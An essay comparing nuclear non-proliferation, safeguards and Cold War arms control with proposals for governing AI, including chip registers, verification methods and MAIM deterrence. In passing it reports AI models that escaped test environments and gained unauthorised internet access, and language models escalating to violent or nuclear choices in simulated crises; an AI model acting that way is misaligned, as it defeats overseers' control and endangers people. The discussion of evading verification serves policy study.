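In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of 8 December 1953, Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and fissile material to an international agency, which would pass it on to other countries for medicine, farming and electricity. He pointed out that the first contributions could be small and that countries would not have to agree on a worldwide inspection system beforehand. The plan therefore avoided the dispute over who should move first, which had blocked the Baruch Plan.

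The IAEA opened in 1957 but never handled much nuclear material, because supplier countries preferred to sell to their customers directly. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the United States built dozens of power reactors in countries such as West Germany, Japan, Brazil and India, while the Soviet Union was the main supplier to the Eastern bloc. Both could attach conditions to what they sold, and they worked together to set up the agency and its safeguards.

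The same trade spread the means of making bombs. Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear security, writes in Asterisk that by 1960 many countries were planning or building plants that could produce fissile material, and that Atoms for Peace sped this up. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 offered different terms to two groups of countries. Those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons. In return they promised not to help anyone else get the bomb and to negotiate towards disarmament, with no deadline. All other members gave up nuclear weapons and accepted IAEA safeguards on their nuclear material, but kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, which can include enrichment.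 Any member can leave on three months' notice.

Robichaud compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier". France and China did not join until 1992, and several countries with active weapons programmes also stayed out. India's nuclear test prompted the main exporters to tighten the system. In 1974 they agreed to sell equipment on a "trigger list" only under IAEA safeguards, and they began the meetings that became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

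### How safeguards work

In a country with a full safeguards agreement, the routine has five steps:

1. The government declares all its peaceful nuclear material and gives the agency the design of each plant that handles it.
2. The plant's operator measures what comes in, what goes out and what is in stock, and reports the figures.
3. Inspectors visit to check the reports. They count fuel assemblies, weigh containers, measure radiation and take samples for laboratories to analyse.
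4. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record movement in places such as the pools that hold spent fuel.
5. The agency asks the government to explain any discrepancy. If it cannot, the agency's board can report the country to the UN Security Council.

The accounting in the second and third steps comes down to one sum:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

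The gap between the nuclear material a country has recorded and the amount measured should be zero, but measurement errors mean it rarely is, so inspectors need to know how large a gap matters. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses a "significant quantity", the amount that might be enough to make a bomb: 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium enriched to 20 percent or more). These figures allow for losses in manufacturing; the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium. Because a country could turn such material into a weapon within weeks, the agency aims to detect a loss within about a month.

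The accounting is easy at a power reactor, because fuel arrives in numbered assemblies that inspectors can count. It is much harder at a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel, where the plutonium is dissolved in acid. If the plant separates 8,000 kg a year and its measurements are accurate to 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors there have to rely heavily on cameras, seals and continuous monitoring.

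A larger weakness was that a treaty member could hide a weapons programme from inspectors, as Iraq did. Inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared sites during the 1980s, but after the Gulf War of 1991, UN teams found a secret programme that relied mainly on plants Iraq had never declared. One of its enrichment methods was a version of a process used at Oak Ridge during the Second World War. In the 1990s the agency also learned that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium.

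The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a second, voluntary agreement. Governments that accept it also declare their uranium mines, research and factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium. The protocol is in force in 140 states, according to Asterisk.

North Korea shows how little the International Atomic Energy Agency can do after it detects a violation. In 1992 the agency's laboratories found signs that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused to let inspectors into two sites where they might have settled the question, announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006.

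### Nine nuclear states

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. Robichaud cites research that traces the warning to a secret study Robert McNamara gave Kennedy a month earlier. McNamara named eight countries that might build bombs within ten years: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. He expected many more to follow as costs fell.

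China, India, Israel and South Africa did build bombs, though only China and Israel had them by 1973. Pakistan and North Korea, which were not on the list of eight, built them later. South Africa dismantled its weapons, which leaves nine nuclear states.

Comparing the nine nuclear states with Kennedy's figure of 25 makes the treaty look more effective than it was, because Kennedy was warning of a danger he wanted to prevent, and many countries gave up the bomb for other reasons. A September 2026 critique of the nuclear analogy in *Foreign Affairs*, which the Azerbaijani news site Minval published in Russian translation, makes this argument at length. The table combines the critique's cases with Robichaud's.

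| Countries | Main reason they ended up without the bomb |
|---|---|
| South Korea, Taiwan | The United States offered protection and access to its market, and threatened to withdraw military support |
| Sweden, Switzerland | Cost |
| Argentina, Brazil | New democratic governments preferred regional cooperation |
| South Africa | The end of apartheid changed its priorities, after it had built six warheads |
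| Iraq, Syria | Israel bombed their reactors in 1981 and 2007; UN teams destroyed what remained of Iraq's programme after 1991 |
| Libya | Prolonged American and British pressure |
| Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine | They exchanged the Soviet weapons on their soil for economic and security assistance |

American security guarantees probably mattered most for rich allies such as West Germany and Japan, which had the industry to build bombs fairly quickly. Robichaud describes the arrangement as a transaction in which allies had to give up their nuclear ambitions to get protection. The Soviet Union suppressed its own allies' nuclear ambitions.

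The treaty still helped. A government may be willing to do without the bomb if its neighbours do the same, and inspections give it a way to check that they have. The treaty also gave governments a shared rule to enforce, which made it easier to agree on sanctions and export controls. Robichaud thinks the norm against getting the bomb may have mattered more than the guarantees, the controls or the threats. This is hard to test because the countries with the strongest norm often had the least need for a bomb.

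North Korea is the only country to have joined the treaty and then built a bomb. This is a good record, but it partly reflects who chose to join, since India, Israel and Pakistan all built bombs and never joined. As the *Foreign Affairs* critique points out, the system could do almost nothing to stop a government that was determined to have the bomb and could withstand outside pressure.

Critics of the treaty have gained more evidence in 2026. Its members meet every five years to review it, and in May the review conference ended without an agreed document, even though the chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, also says that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to negotiate away its programme have not succeeded. The 2015 and 2022 conferences failed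 too, and the treaty remains in force. But repeated failure makes it harder to persuade countries without the bomb to accept stricter inspections, especially since the nuclear powers have not met their disarmament commitments.

### An IAEA, an NPT and Atoms for Peace for AI

Sam Altman and two other founders of OpenAI wrote in May 2023 that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". This agency would oversee projects above some level of capability or compute. It would inspect AI systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they released their models.

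Robichaud objects that the IAEA relies on experts agreeing about what a safe reactor is and which activities could lead to a bomb, and that there is no such agreement about AI. Nuclear inspectors also try to separate peaceful uses from military ones, whereas AI safety researchers worry just as much about civilian systems that their developers cannot control.

Röhrlich replies that nuclear technology had no clear line either. Most proliferation crises were disputes over where to draw it, which governments settled through long political, legal and technical negotiations. They chose a system they could agree on over more foolproof alternatives. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks governments need a perfect definition before they can act on AI. But the nuclear negotiators could rely on physical facts, such as how much plutonium a bomb needs, and nobody has a comparable figure for a dangerous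 AI model.

Three other proposals deal with who may have advanced AI or the chips to build it:

| Proposal | Who could have the technology | What others would get |
|---|---|---|
| "Chips for Peace" (Cullen O'Keefe, 2024) | States that regulate their own frontier AI; members would jointly withhold chips and other essential inputs from states that did not take part | A broad share in the benefits of AI |
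| A chip regime modelled on the NPT (Haydn Belfield, now at Google DeepMind) | Only states with strong enough domestic regulation could hold powerful chips | A way to qualify, by passing and enforcing such rules |
| "NPT+" (Emery-Xu and colleagues, 2024) | A limited number of states, subject to norms on how they use it | A share in the benefits |

Hatz describes the first and third of these in more detail. Belfield's version is arguably fairer than the original treaty, because the NPT used a fixed date to decide which countries counted as nuclear powers, whereas any country could in principle meet a standard of regulation. However, someone would have to judge whether a country met it, and if that were the United States, China would have the same complaint that the Soviet Union had about the Baruch Plan. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), the two countries control more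 than two-thirds of the world's compute, so a club that excluded either would leave out a large part of the compute it was meant to control.

Sharing the benefits of AI carries the risk that India's test revealed. Countries given chips, like countries given research reactors, could use them for something else. It would be safer to let countries use a model that stays in a member's data centre, much as a power company can buy reactor fuel without owning an enrichment plant. The supplier could then cut off a customer that misused the model, though customers might not want to depend on a model they could lose access to.

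A more serious difficulty is that the NPT was mainly meant to stop more countries from getting the bomb, and did much less to restrain those that already had it. Robichaud notes that at the end of the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other. IAEA inspectors do not police the nuclear powers' weapons programmes. But if the greatest danger is that someone builds a superintelligence and loses control of it, the developers most likely to do so are in the United States and China. An IAEA for superintelligence would therefore have to inspect AI development in two nuclear powers.

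Some specialists would start with national law. Daalder objects in *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* that no government lets a company own a nuclear weapon, yet AI companies face almost no rules for a technology that Dario Amodei has compared to weaponisable nuclear material. LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI domestically is more urgent and harder than designing international frameworks. Nuclear safeguards partly support this view, because international inspectors check records that national law requires operators to keep. An international AI agency would have little to check in a country whose government did not know where its large data centres were.

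### How many chips it takes

A rough calculation shows why chips attract people who want something to count. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the individual multiplications and additions that a chip performs. Suppose a chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about what an Nvidia H100 manages in practice. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it completes about 3.5 × 10²¹. The number of chips required is therefore

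10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000.

That is about 3,600 servers with eight chips each, weighing several hundred tonnes in total. With cooling, they would draw around 40 megawatts of electricity, as much as a small town. A cluster this large is much harder to hide than 8 kg of plutonium.

Chips are also easier to count than plutonium. They are separate objects with serial numbers, so an inspector can count them exactly, as with fuel assemblies at a reactor. But chips give off no radiation, so an inspector cannot find an undeclared one by its traces, a drawback Hatz takes from Girish Sastry and colleagues.

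A developer with fewer chips can train for longer. The same run takes 290 days with 10,000 chips and 580 days with 5,000. A smuggler could collect the chips in small lots from many brokers. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in AI Frontiers, cite reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips to China despite American export controls. If ten million such chips existed, 29,000 would be 0.3 percent of them, so a register would have to be more than 99.7 percent complete to rule out a hidden cluster of that size.

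A developer could distribute training across several sites. Ten sites with 2,900 chips each would draw only 4 megawatts apiece and look like ordinary commercial data centres. The sites would need to synchronise their copies of the model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which would take about 27 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-a-second line. That is too slow for the usual method, in which chips exchange updates every few seconds. But if each site worked alone for five hours between exchanges, the exchanges would take up only about 8 percent of the time. Engineers have trained smaller models in roughly this way. Inspectors would therefore have to count all the chips that one developer controls, wherever they are.

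Better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given model, whereas the amount of plutonium in a significant quantity has not changed since the 1970s, because the physics of a chain reaction does not change. The table assumes that the number of chips halves every six months, the rate Emery-Xu and colleagues cite for image recognition, though language models may improve at a different rate.

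| Time after the first model | Chips needed to match it in 100 days |
|---|---|
| At the start | 29,000 |
| One year | 7,200 |
| Two years | 1,800 |
| Three years | 450 |

A similar improvement in bomb design would have cut the plutonium in a significant quantity from 8 kg to 125 grams in three years. Faster chips would lower the numbers further.

How much this matters depends on the government's goal. If it wants to keep its lead over a rival, it can tolerate the rival matching three-year-old models, because its own developers have used the same algorithmic improvements to move ahead. If it wants to stop anyone from having a model that can help design a biological weapon, a limit on chips only delays the spread of such models by a few years.

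A trillion-weight model stored at one byte per weight takes up one terabyte and fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold it, so two ordinary eight-chip servers can run it. A thief needs 16 chips instead of 29,000 to run one copy, and one copy might be all a terrorist group wants. If a developer publishes the weights, nobody has to steal them, and the developer cannot take them back.

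Of these four problems, smuggling and distributed training are most like those nuclear inspectors already deal with, and better registers and more inspections would reduce both. Better algorithms and copied weights have no close nuclear counterpart. Because of them, chip controls work best on the newest and largest models, and only for a limited time.

### The case against the nuclear model

Horowitz and Kahn conclude from these weaknesses that the nuclear system is the wrong model. They describe it as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others cannot get without them. Enriched uranium and plutonium meet this condition, but Horowitz and Kahn think chips do not, even though TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones. Export controls give Chinese firms a strong incentive to develop their own chips, and Horowitz and Kahn expect those firms to catch up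 eventually. The controls can give a government a temporary advantage, but the government then has to decide how to use it.

They add that if freely available models are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, controlling the best chips will not prevent the uses that matter. They recommend building on bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration.

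Standards bodies suit medical software or automated bank loans, where companies want customers to trust their products. They work less well against a government that wants to break the rules in secret. Countries follow aviation standards largely because their airlines could not otherwise fly abroad, but a laboratory that trained a dangerous model for its own government's use would face no such penalty. Horowitz and Kahn give this case little weight because they consider superintelligence an ambiguous and unproven idea, but someone who thinks superintelligence is likely will find standards bodies inadequate.

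The *Foreign Affairs* critique agrees that chips, data and models are harder to track than nuclear material, and adds two political objections. The first is that private companies build AI for profit and move faster than governments can regulate them. The second is that AI has not caused a disaster comparable to Hiroshima. In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that their models had left test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The disclosures caused alarm in Washington, but the incidents were remote from most people's lives and did no large-scale damage, so they are unlikely to sustain the political pressure that a lasting inspection system needs. The critique also warns against waiting for a disaster.

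India's test and the discoveries in Iraq led to the main improvements in nuclear safeguards, which supports the point about shocks. Governments also act slowly. More than sixteen years passed between Eisenhower's speech and the treaty's entry into force, and 27 more before the Additional Protocol. Private ownership is a problem in some ways but a help in others. Perry World House, writing about military uses of AI, observes that companies' standards and testing practices are already partly public, which makes them easier to write into an agreement than the methods of a secret government programme.

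### Baker's case that inspectors could manage

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), AI policy researcher Mauricio Baker argued that, with enough preparation, verifying limits on AI would be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors had already handled. To prepare, engineers would develop ways to check what chips are doing without revealing a company's secrets. Governments would set up an incomplete inspection system early, with the legal powers to close its gaps quickly once they had the political will.

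The second part answers some of the *Foreign Affairs* critique. The IAEA already had inspectors, laboratories and agreements with most countries when the discoveries in Iraq created support for stricter rules. If a serious AI accident happened tomorrow, governments would have to start from almost nothing.

Inspections pose a harder privacy problem at data centres than at nuclear plants. An enrichment plant does one job, so an inspector learns little there about the rest of the country's economy or armed forces. A data centre, however, may hold bank records, a company's model weights and military planning software on neighbouring racks.

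The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way around this in 2023. Each chip would occasionally store a digital fingerprint of the weights it was working on. The developer would later have to produce a record of its training that matched the fingerprints, and inspectors would re-run short parts of it to make sure the record was genuine. They would need to check only a sample of chips. If a fraction *f* of a developer's chips are working on a hidden project, the chance of finding at least one of them in *n* random checks is

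1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

Suppose a company has 290,000 registered chips and secretly uses 29,000 of them, or 10 percent, for a forbidden run. Inspectors would need only 44 checks for a 99 percent chance of catching it. If the company used 2,900 chips to lower that risk, inspectors would need 459 checks, but the run would take almost three years. Checking chips therefore has an advantage over measuring plutonium in acid. But the formula assumes that the fingerprints cannot be faked, and the sample would not include chips that the company never registered. Inspectors had the same problem in Iraq, which did not declare all of its nuclear work.

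*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 report by Baker and several colleagues, addresses such gaps by combining six largely independent methods. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower protection. If each method missed a given violation half the time and they failed independently, all six would miss it 1.6 percent of the time. An unregistered data centre would defeat all three technical methods, and under the same assumptions the three that rely on people would all miss it 12.5 percent of the time.

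Baker and his colleagues acknowledged that engineers had yet to build many of these devices or test them against a determined opponent. IAEA seals and cameras, by contrast, went through decades of such testing. The technical half of the proposal therefore still needs research, and a government could not yet rely on it in a treaty.

The methods that rely on people could start sooner. A later article in AI Frontiers argues that a slowdown agreed with China would not need futuristic technology, because both countries could give auditors comprehensive access to their main AI companies. Companies would dislike this, and each government would suspect the other's auditors of spying. But a large training project needs many engineers, and even in a closed society it is difficult to keep them all quiet or coach them all to tell auditors the same false story.

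Baker disagrees with Horowitz and Kahn less than it seems, because they mostly write about different goals. Baker's proposals cover development and deployment on thousands of advanced chips, while Horowitz and Kahn doubt that anyone can stop capable models from spreading around the world. The arithmetic on chips supports both. Inspectors could plausibly check a limit on the largest training runs in a few countries, provided governments let them in. They could not stop abilities that are already two or three years old from spreading to everyone else, so countries would need other defences against those abilities, such as better computer security and controls on the ingredients for biological weapons.

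Hatz reports an argument by Alan Hickey, based on a US-Soviet missile treaty, that designers should make permitted and restricted AI systems easier for inspectors to tell apart. Chipmakers could, for instance, sell chips that can run models but connect to one another too slowly for efficient large-scale training. An inspector who found a building full of these chips would have less reason to ask what the owner intended. The 1946 consultants hoped to simplify the inspection of uranium mines in the same way. Distributed training would weaken the distinction because it is designed to work over slow connections, so chipmakers would have to keep revising the limit on connection speed.

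## Deterrence and agreements between rivals after the Cuban missile crisis

The Non-Proliferation Treaty mostly bound countries that had no nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their own weapons through a separate series of agreements that began in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1946 each had wanted the other to make the first big concession, but after the crisis they found several things they could agree on with very little trust.

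### Thirteen days in October 1962

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed launch sites for Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Khrushchev had sent the missiles in secret, partly to deter an American invasion and partly because he had so few that could reach the United States from Soviet soil. Kennedy's military advisers wanted to bomb the sites and then invade. He chose a naval blockade instead and announced it on 22 October. Six days later Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy promised in public not to invade Cuba, and in private to remove American missiles from Turkey.

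Neither leader wanted a war, but neither fully controlled his own forces. Three incidents on 27 October could have started one:

- A Soviet crew in Cuba shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot without permission from Moscow. Kennedy's advisers took it for a deliberate escalation.
- Another U-2, on a mission near the North Pole, strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters went up to intercept it, and American fighters armed with nuclear missiles went up to protect it.
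- American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. They did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one account the captain thought war had begun and wanted to fire, and a senior officer on board, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Witnesses disagree about how close he came.

An invasion would also have been far more dangerous than the Joint Chiefs realised, because Soviet troops in Cuba had about 100 short-range nuclear weapons. Messages between the two leaders travelled slowly. One of Khrushchev's letters took about 12 hours to reach Kennedy, and Moscow broadcast his final offer on the radio to save time.

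### From the hotline to New START

| Agreement | What both countries accepted | How they checked | What they left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, June 1963 | A direct teletype link | Regular test messages | All weapons |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 | No nuclear tests in the air, in space or under water | Each side's own instruments | Underground tests |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, May 1972 | Two defensive sites each, with up to 100 interceptors per site | Satellites and other remote monitoring | Most research |
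| Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) interim agreement, May 1972 | A five-year freeze on launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites and other remote monitoring | Bombers and the number of warheads on each missile |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, December 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspectors on site, plus satellites | Missiles on ships and aircraft |
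| New START, April 2010 | 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each | Inspectors, exchanges of data and satellites | Stored and short-range warheads |

The hotline required neither side to give anything up. It carried text instead of speech, which gave translators time and left less room for misunderstanding. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the area were only going to help the ship.

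The test ban had been under negotiation since 1958. The main obstacle was underground tests, because a small explosion could be mistaken for an earthquake when measured from a distance. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept two or three. In July 1963 the negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty and finished in less than two weeks. Each country could detect violations of the remaining ban from outside the other's territory, as with the halt to hydrogen bomb tests that Vannevar Bush had suggested in 1952. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the arms race, and both countries carried out more tests after it than before.

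The ABM Treaty restricted missile defences. This left both sides' cities open to attack, but it removed one reason for the two governments to build more missiles. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles, and a surprise attack would destroy 95 percent of the victim's. The victim can still destroy the attacker's main cities with the remaining 50, so the attacker gains nothing. If the attacker can shoot down 50 missiles, however, it might escape unharmed. To get 50 missiles through again, the victim would need 100 to survive the attack, which requires a force of 2,000. A defence that stops 50 missiles therefore gives the rival a reason to build 1,000 more.

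Satellite images showed how many missile silos each country had, but not how many warheads each missile carried. SALT therefore froze the number of launchers, and the United States and the Soviet Union put more warheads on each missile. The Soviet stockpile more than tripled between 1970 and 1986.

In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, Mikhail Gorbachev accepted foreign inspectors, whom Soviet governments had refused for four decades. American inspectors monitored the gates of a missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. The banned SS-20 missile looked the same from the outside as the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles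 in all.

Most of this system no longer exists. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. It left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026, which ended the last agreed limits on the two largest arsenals.

### Three explanations for the agreements

One explanation is mutual vulnerability, where each rival can inflict unacceptable damage on the other whatever the other does first. More weapons then add little, so each side gives up little by limiting them. In Fujimoto and Benz's account, the United States first tried to lock in its lead, the lead shrank, and arms control began once further competition was making both sides less secure. This explanation fits 1972 well, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in long-range missiles, and it fits the failure of 1946, when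 only the United States had bombs. It fits 1963 less well, because the United States then had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union.

If this explanation holds for AI, the United States and China will accept serious limits only when neither believes it can win outright. A government that expected lasting dominance from superintelligence would have little reason to stop pursuing it, and its rival would rightly fear that government.

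The second explanation is that compliance became easier to check. In 1946, international control would have meant sending geologists and plant managers into the Soviet Union. By the 1960s, a country could learn much from aircraft, seismometers and satellites without asking permission. This explains what the agreements covered better than when governments signed them, since American satellites were photographing Soviet missile sites more than a decade before SALT. It also fits the INF Treaty poorly, because that treaty required intrusive inspections, which Gorbachev wanted an agreement enough to accept.

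If AI follows the same pattern, limits will apply to things outsiders can count, such as chips and large data centres, and competition will move to better algorithms and other things that are hidden from them, as it moved to warheads after SALT. Fujimoto and Benz doubt that agreements can go further. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat, while methods for examining the inside of a neural network do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

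The third explanation is fright, which best accounts for the timing of the hotline and the test ban. Kennedy and Khrushchev had both learned that they could lose control of a crisis. But Hiroshima had frightened people too, and no agreement followed. The difference may be that in 1962 both leaders felt in danger at the same time and from the same cause. Diplomats had also spent five years on the test ban and had an agreement nearly ready to sign, which helped.

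On this account, an AI agreement would come soon after a serious accident and would contain only what officials had already drafted. The accident would have to alarm both governments. If each blamed the other, they might race faster out of fear.

The 1963 agreements seem to have required both fear after the crisis and an easy way to verify compliance, while mutual vulnerability mattered more for the 1972 arms limits. Governments could prepare for a similar combination of fear and easy verification in AI by having inspection methods ready before an accident, as Mauricio Baker proposes. They have much less control over whether AI will leave them equally vulnerable.

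### How much was luck

People who took part in the Cold War have disputed that it was a success. Kennedy later put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. McNamara learned only in 1992 that nuclear warheads for the Soviet short-range weapons had been in Cuba, and concluded that luck had prevented a nuclear war. Another close call came in September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles.

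The absence of nuclear war since 1962 is weak evidence that the danger was small. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 percent every year, the world would have had a 53 percent chance of getting through the 64 years to 2026 without one. At 2 percent a year, that chance falls to 27 percent, and at 3 percent, to 14 percent. None of these chances is low enough to rule out the corresponding annual risk, so the record is consistent both with deterrence that worked well and with deterrence that was likely to fail eventually.

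The hotline and later agreements are still worth copying because they were meant to leave less to luck. The objection is stronger against plans to create a new balance of threats, especially if AI gives advice in a crisis. Arkhipov and Petrov both hesitated when they could have acted. By contrast, Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises, and all of them tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly. Most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. A 2025 study of 12 newer models found that better reasoning did not remove the problem. Developers have since replaced many of these models, so the results are limited evidence of how current ones would behave.

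### Locks on nuclear weapons and safety methods for AI

Rivals can reduce a shared danger by helping each other control dangerous technology. The best-known example is the permissive action link, a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. In 1960 members of Congress visited American nuclear weapons in Europe and found that little more than a lone sentry kept some of them out of allied hands. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons.

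The basic device is a switch that interrupts the circuit needed to arm the weapon:

1. The crew receives a code from higher command, separately from the weapon.
2. They enter it through a control unit, and the switch closes only if the code is correct.
3. In later versions, a few wrong attempts disable the weapon. With a six-digit code and five attempts, a thief would have a 1 in 200,000 chance of guessing it.
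4. Designers also placed later locks deep inside the weapon, so that nobody could bypass them without taking it apart.

The lock protects against theft and against an officer acting without orders. It does nothing to stop a leader who has the code.

The United States wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks too. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described them in a public speech, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about them. The early locks were simple enough that engineers needed little more than the idea to build one, and the idea did not help Soviet engineers build a better bomb. It is hard to establish how much the speech influenced later Soviet locks.

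In the 1990s Chinese weapons scientists asked about the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, but the Clinton administration declined to share the technology. By then the locks were part of the weapon's internal design. American officials feared that explaining them would expose secrets about American warheads, and China would have had to reveal some of its own design to fit them. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared cases like these in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). He found that a country can share simple safety technology with little contact, but complex technology depends on practical knowledge that experts have to teach in person. To do this, each side must trust the other not to use the contact to learn secrets. American and Russian laboratories built this trust in the 1990s and worked together on guarding nuclear material.

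Civilian cooperation with China had been easier. According to *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026), it grew out of the political opening of the early 1970s and extended to nuclear power, safety and security. But NTI (2026), an American nuclear security organisation, reports that rivalry has derailed official contacts, ten years after the United States and China opened a joint centre near Beijing. Experts from both countries still met there unofficially in July 2026.

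Ding's finding suggests how to sort AI safety methods:

| Method | What a rival might gain | Way to share it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that require two people to unlock model weights | Better protection for its own models, but no help in training them | Publish it |
| Reports of accidents and misbehaviour | Hints about what the newest models can do | Send an edited version to other governments |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Hazardous information in some questions, and a chance to train models to pass | Publish the method but keep the questions private |
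| Training that makes a model follow instructions reliably | A more useful model | Accept some loss of advantage |
| Close study of a particular model's internal workings | Possibly the weights themselves | Let experts work together under supervision |

The first two are the safest to share. The locks for weights protect against theft and misuse, but many researchers worry more about models that their developers cannot control. The training methods that address this danger are the hardest to separate from methods that make models more capable. For example, training on people's ratings of a model's answers came partly from safety research and contributed greatly to ChatGPT's success as a product.

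### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some proposals would use threats to restrain a rival's AI development. In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, described a form of deterrence they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

They argued that a country with sole control of superintelligence might be able to dominate every other country, and that a country that lost control of it might destroy them. Its rivals would be in danger either way, so they would sabotage the project before it succeeded. A government that expected this would not try. In reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) added in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that frontier AI is easy to sabotage, because it needs enormous data centres that give off a lot of heat and are hard to put underground,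 and because most laboratories have weak security.

The attacks would escalate in steps, to give the rival a chance to back down:

1. Covert sabotage, such as quietly spoiling a training run.
2. Open cyberattacks on data centres.
3. Physical attacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Wider hostilities that threaten targets unrelated to AI.

To keep this stable, governments would tell each other which activities would provoke an attack, build data centres far from cities, and move from spying towards agreed inspections. They would also avoid protecting their projects so heavily that a rival could no longer stop them. This condition resembles the ABM Treaty, in which both sides chose to remain open to attack. Delaney points out in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that someone who favours MAIM might advise companies not to adopt the highest level of computer security.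 Unlike the treaty, this would also make it easier for other governments, and perhaps criminals, to steal the models.

MAIM takes its name from mutual assured destruction but works differently. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that Cold War deterrence held because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on the threat to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is about preventive attack, not retaliation, and say the comparison with mutual assured destruction was only meant to help explain it. They instead compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

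That reply weakens the historical case for MAIM, because China, unlike Iran, can strike back with nuclear weapons. A closer precedent is from 1963 and 1964, when American officials considered attacking China's nuclear plants before its first test and sounded out Moscow about cooperating. President Johnson decided against an attack, although China had no nuclear weapon to retaliate with.

### Red lines, hidden projects and late attacks

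In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis examined MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence. For example, a rival must be unable to reach its goal without crossing a line, and others must be able to see it cross. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at fully automated AI research, which Abecassis thinks is about as late as possible. A developer could also approach that line in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. MAIM's reasoning is also circular, because the threat of attack is meant to persuade rivals to admit inspectors, but nobody can make a convincing threat over a line they cannot yet monitor.

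Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested the threat. They add that if talks fail to make a government's limits clear, the government can signal them with a small act of sabotage.

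The first half of this answer is persuasive, but the second half looks risky in light of the Cuban crisis. Kennedy's advisers took the shooting down of a U-2 as a deliberate message from Moscow, which had not ordered it. A failed training run would be even harder to interpret, since it might result from sabotage, an accident or a programming error.

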